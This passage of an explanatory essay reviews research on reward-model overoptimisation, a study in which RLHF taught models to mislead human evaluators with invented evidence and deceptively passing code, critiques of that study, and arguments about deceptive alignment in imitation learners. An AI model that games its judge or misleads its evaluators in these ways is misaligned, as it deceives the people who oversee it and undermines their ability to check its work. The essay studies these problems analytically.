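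Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a learned reward model before people began to like its summaries less. They trained several summary policies against an early version of their reward model, with different penalties for departing from the supervised model. Raters compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, their approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries that the reward model rated higher were the ones people liked less. One of the heavily optimised policies had a divergence of 250 from the supervised model.

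The reward model was a fairly good judge of ordinary summaries. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. This small bias has little effect on one comparison, but a policy can exploit it in every summary it writes.

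Better reward models can postpone the problem. Optimising for ROUGE, which only counts overlapping words, stopped helping sooner and at a much lower quality than optimising for the learned reward. But doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size by only about 1.8.

### When people approve wrong answers

In that experiment, people could see that the summaries had become worse. The problem is harder to detect if people make the same mistakes as the reward model. Wen and colleagues designed a study to measure this, and found that RLHF raised approval of answers without making the answers much more correct.

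In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Both tasks have known correct answers or tests, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right.

They trained seven-billion-parameter models first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

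Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers about stories, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Neither group was told which version of the model had produced an answer. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF (%) |
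|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

After the model was trained with the specialised reward model, human evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors.

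In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy during training. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward little except convincing arguments.

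Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full text, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. Both models lost that access at the same time, so the test does not show which loss mattered more.

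They did not repeat the human-evaluator study, the version with the specialised reward model, or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since people often can't check a long source either. That is true of some human feedback, but it does not explain why the policy should be unable to read the story.

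The people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, and the critique does not dispute this. But the experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to get the answer right, so it is poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect.

### From the writers' limit to the judge's

A learned judge lets a model do better than the people who wrote its examples. Raters preferred the summary model's summaries to those the Reddit authors wrote, for example, and Llama 2's developers relied on the same idea when they argued that people can judge answers they could not write. How far the model can improve then depends on which mistakes the judge makes.

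Repeated filtering by an unreliable judge can produce a very reliable model if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model becomes an exact clone of the accepted answers, it is right 69 per cent of the time. Each further round of filtering and cloning multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.25, so accuracy rises to 84 and then 92 per cent.

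Now suppose the judge accepts every right answer and rejects all wrong ones except the fifth that repeat an error the judge also makes. The first round raises accuracy to 83 per cent, and more rounds change nothing, because the judge accepts everything the model now writes. If the judge scores that error slightly higher than the right answer, further training on its scores will make the model less accurate.

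This is the same difference as in the vote among chess players, where random mistakes cancel out but shared ones remain. An exact answer checker avoids this problem for the final answer, though not for the reasoning behind it. For essays or advice, developers can collect new human comparisons of the model's latest answers, as OpenAI and Meta did, but this corrects only the mistakes that people notice.

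### Whether imitation is safer

A cloned model has no judge to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, therefore rates the risk that a model exploits the systems used to train it as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but only low to medium for imitation. Some researchers also see the demonstrator ceiling as a safety advantage, because a model that acts like a person should not do things that no person would do.

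*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes this case for even very advanced systems. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would use such control to allow human extinction. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so training pushes it away from this outcome. A reinforcement learner might predict what people would do equally well, but it chooses its actions for their reward.

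Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so the imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue goals by any means available. They reply that human behaviour is easy to tell apart from behaviour that is optimal in this extreme sense, because no one has ever behaved that way, and a model that failed to distinguish the two would fit its data badly.

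Another argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a model needs some ability to plan in order to predict people who make plans, and that the part of the model that does this planning might pursue its own goals. The reply is that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can compute which emails a person would send to buy computers without sending them.

Cohen and Hutter are most cautious about an argument from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, that a goal-seeking part of the network might imitate people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then act on its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would not make the imitation more accurate, because it would only pass on the output of whatever part did the imitating. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove it or put its parameters to better use.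 They admit that this answer is not decisive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

A critic on an online forum replies that imitation gives up a great deal for this safety, because people go on learning for months or years after they first meet a subject, while an ordinary clone copies what they do at one stage of that process. The critic's example is AlphaZero, a program that improves at chess by playing against itself. A network trained on records of AlphaZero's progress up to grandmaster level might play like a grandmaster, but the critic doubts that it could go on to reach a far higher level without further training. A defender of imitation answers that a good enough copy of a person would also copy how the person learns.

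Adding a separate learning process could remove the limit, but the safety argument would no longer apply to the result. The critic's example is a Pac-Man program that first learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, then trains to maximise its score and soon stops being kind. Most leading language models are also trained by reinforcement learning after imitation learning, and Cohen and Hutter's argument is not meant for systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term.

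In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano raises a different problem: an imitator may be unable to do what its demonstrator does. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds, with the pile collapsing 5 per cent of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because failure is the only human behaviour it can reproduce. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so giving probability to slow stacking does nothing to lower the robot's cloning loss. Yet the person would much rather the robot stacked the blocks slowly than failed.

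This example shows that training a system to imitate people does not guarantee that it will behave as they would overall, especially if it is better than they are at some things and worse at others. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by assuming an imitator advanced enough to copy people well. The example does not show that imitation is dangerous, since the robot only knocks over some blocks.

Christiano suggests fixing this by giving the robot an objective to maximise. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either would let the robot stack the blocks slowly, but it could also learn to exploit errors in the inferred goal or the rater's scores.
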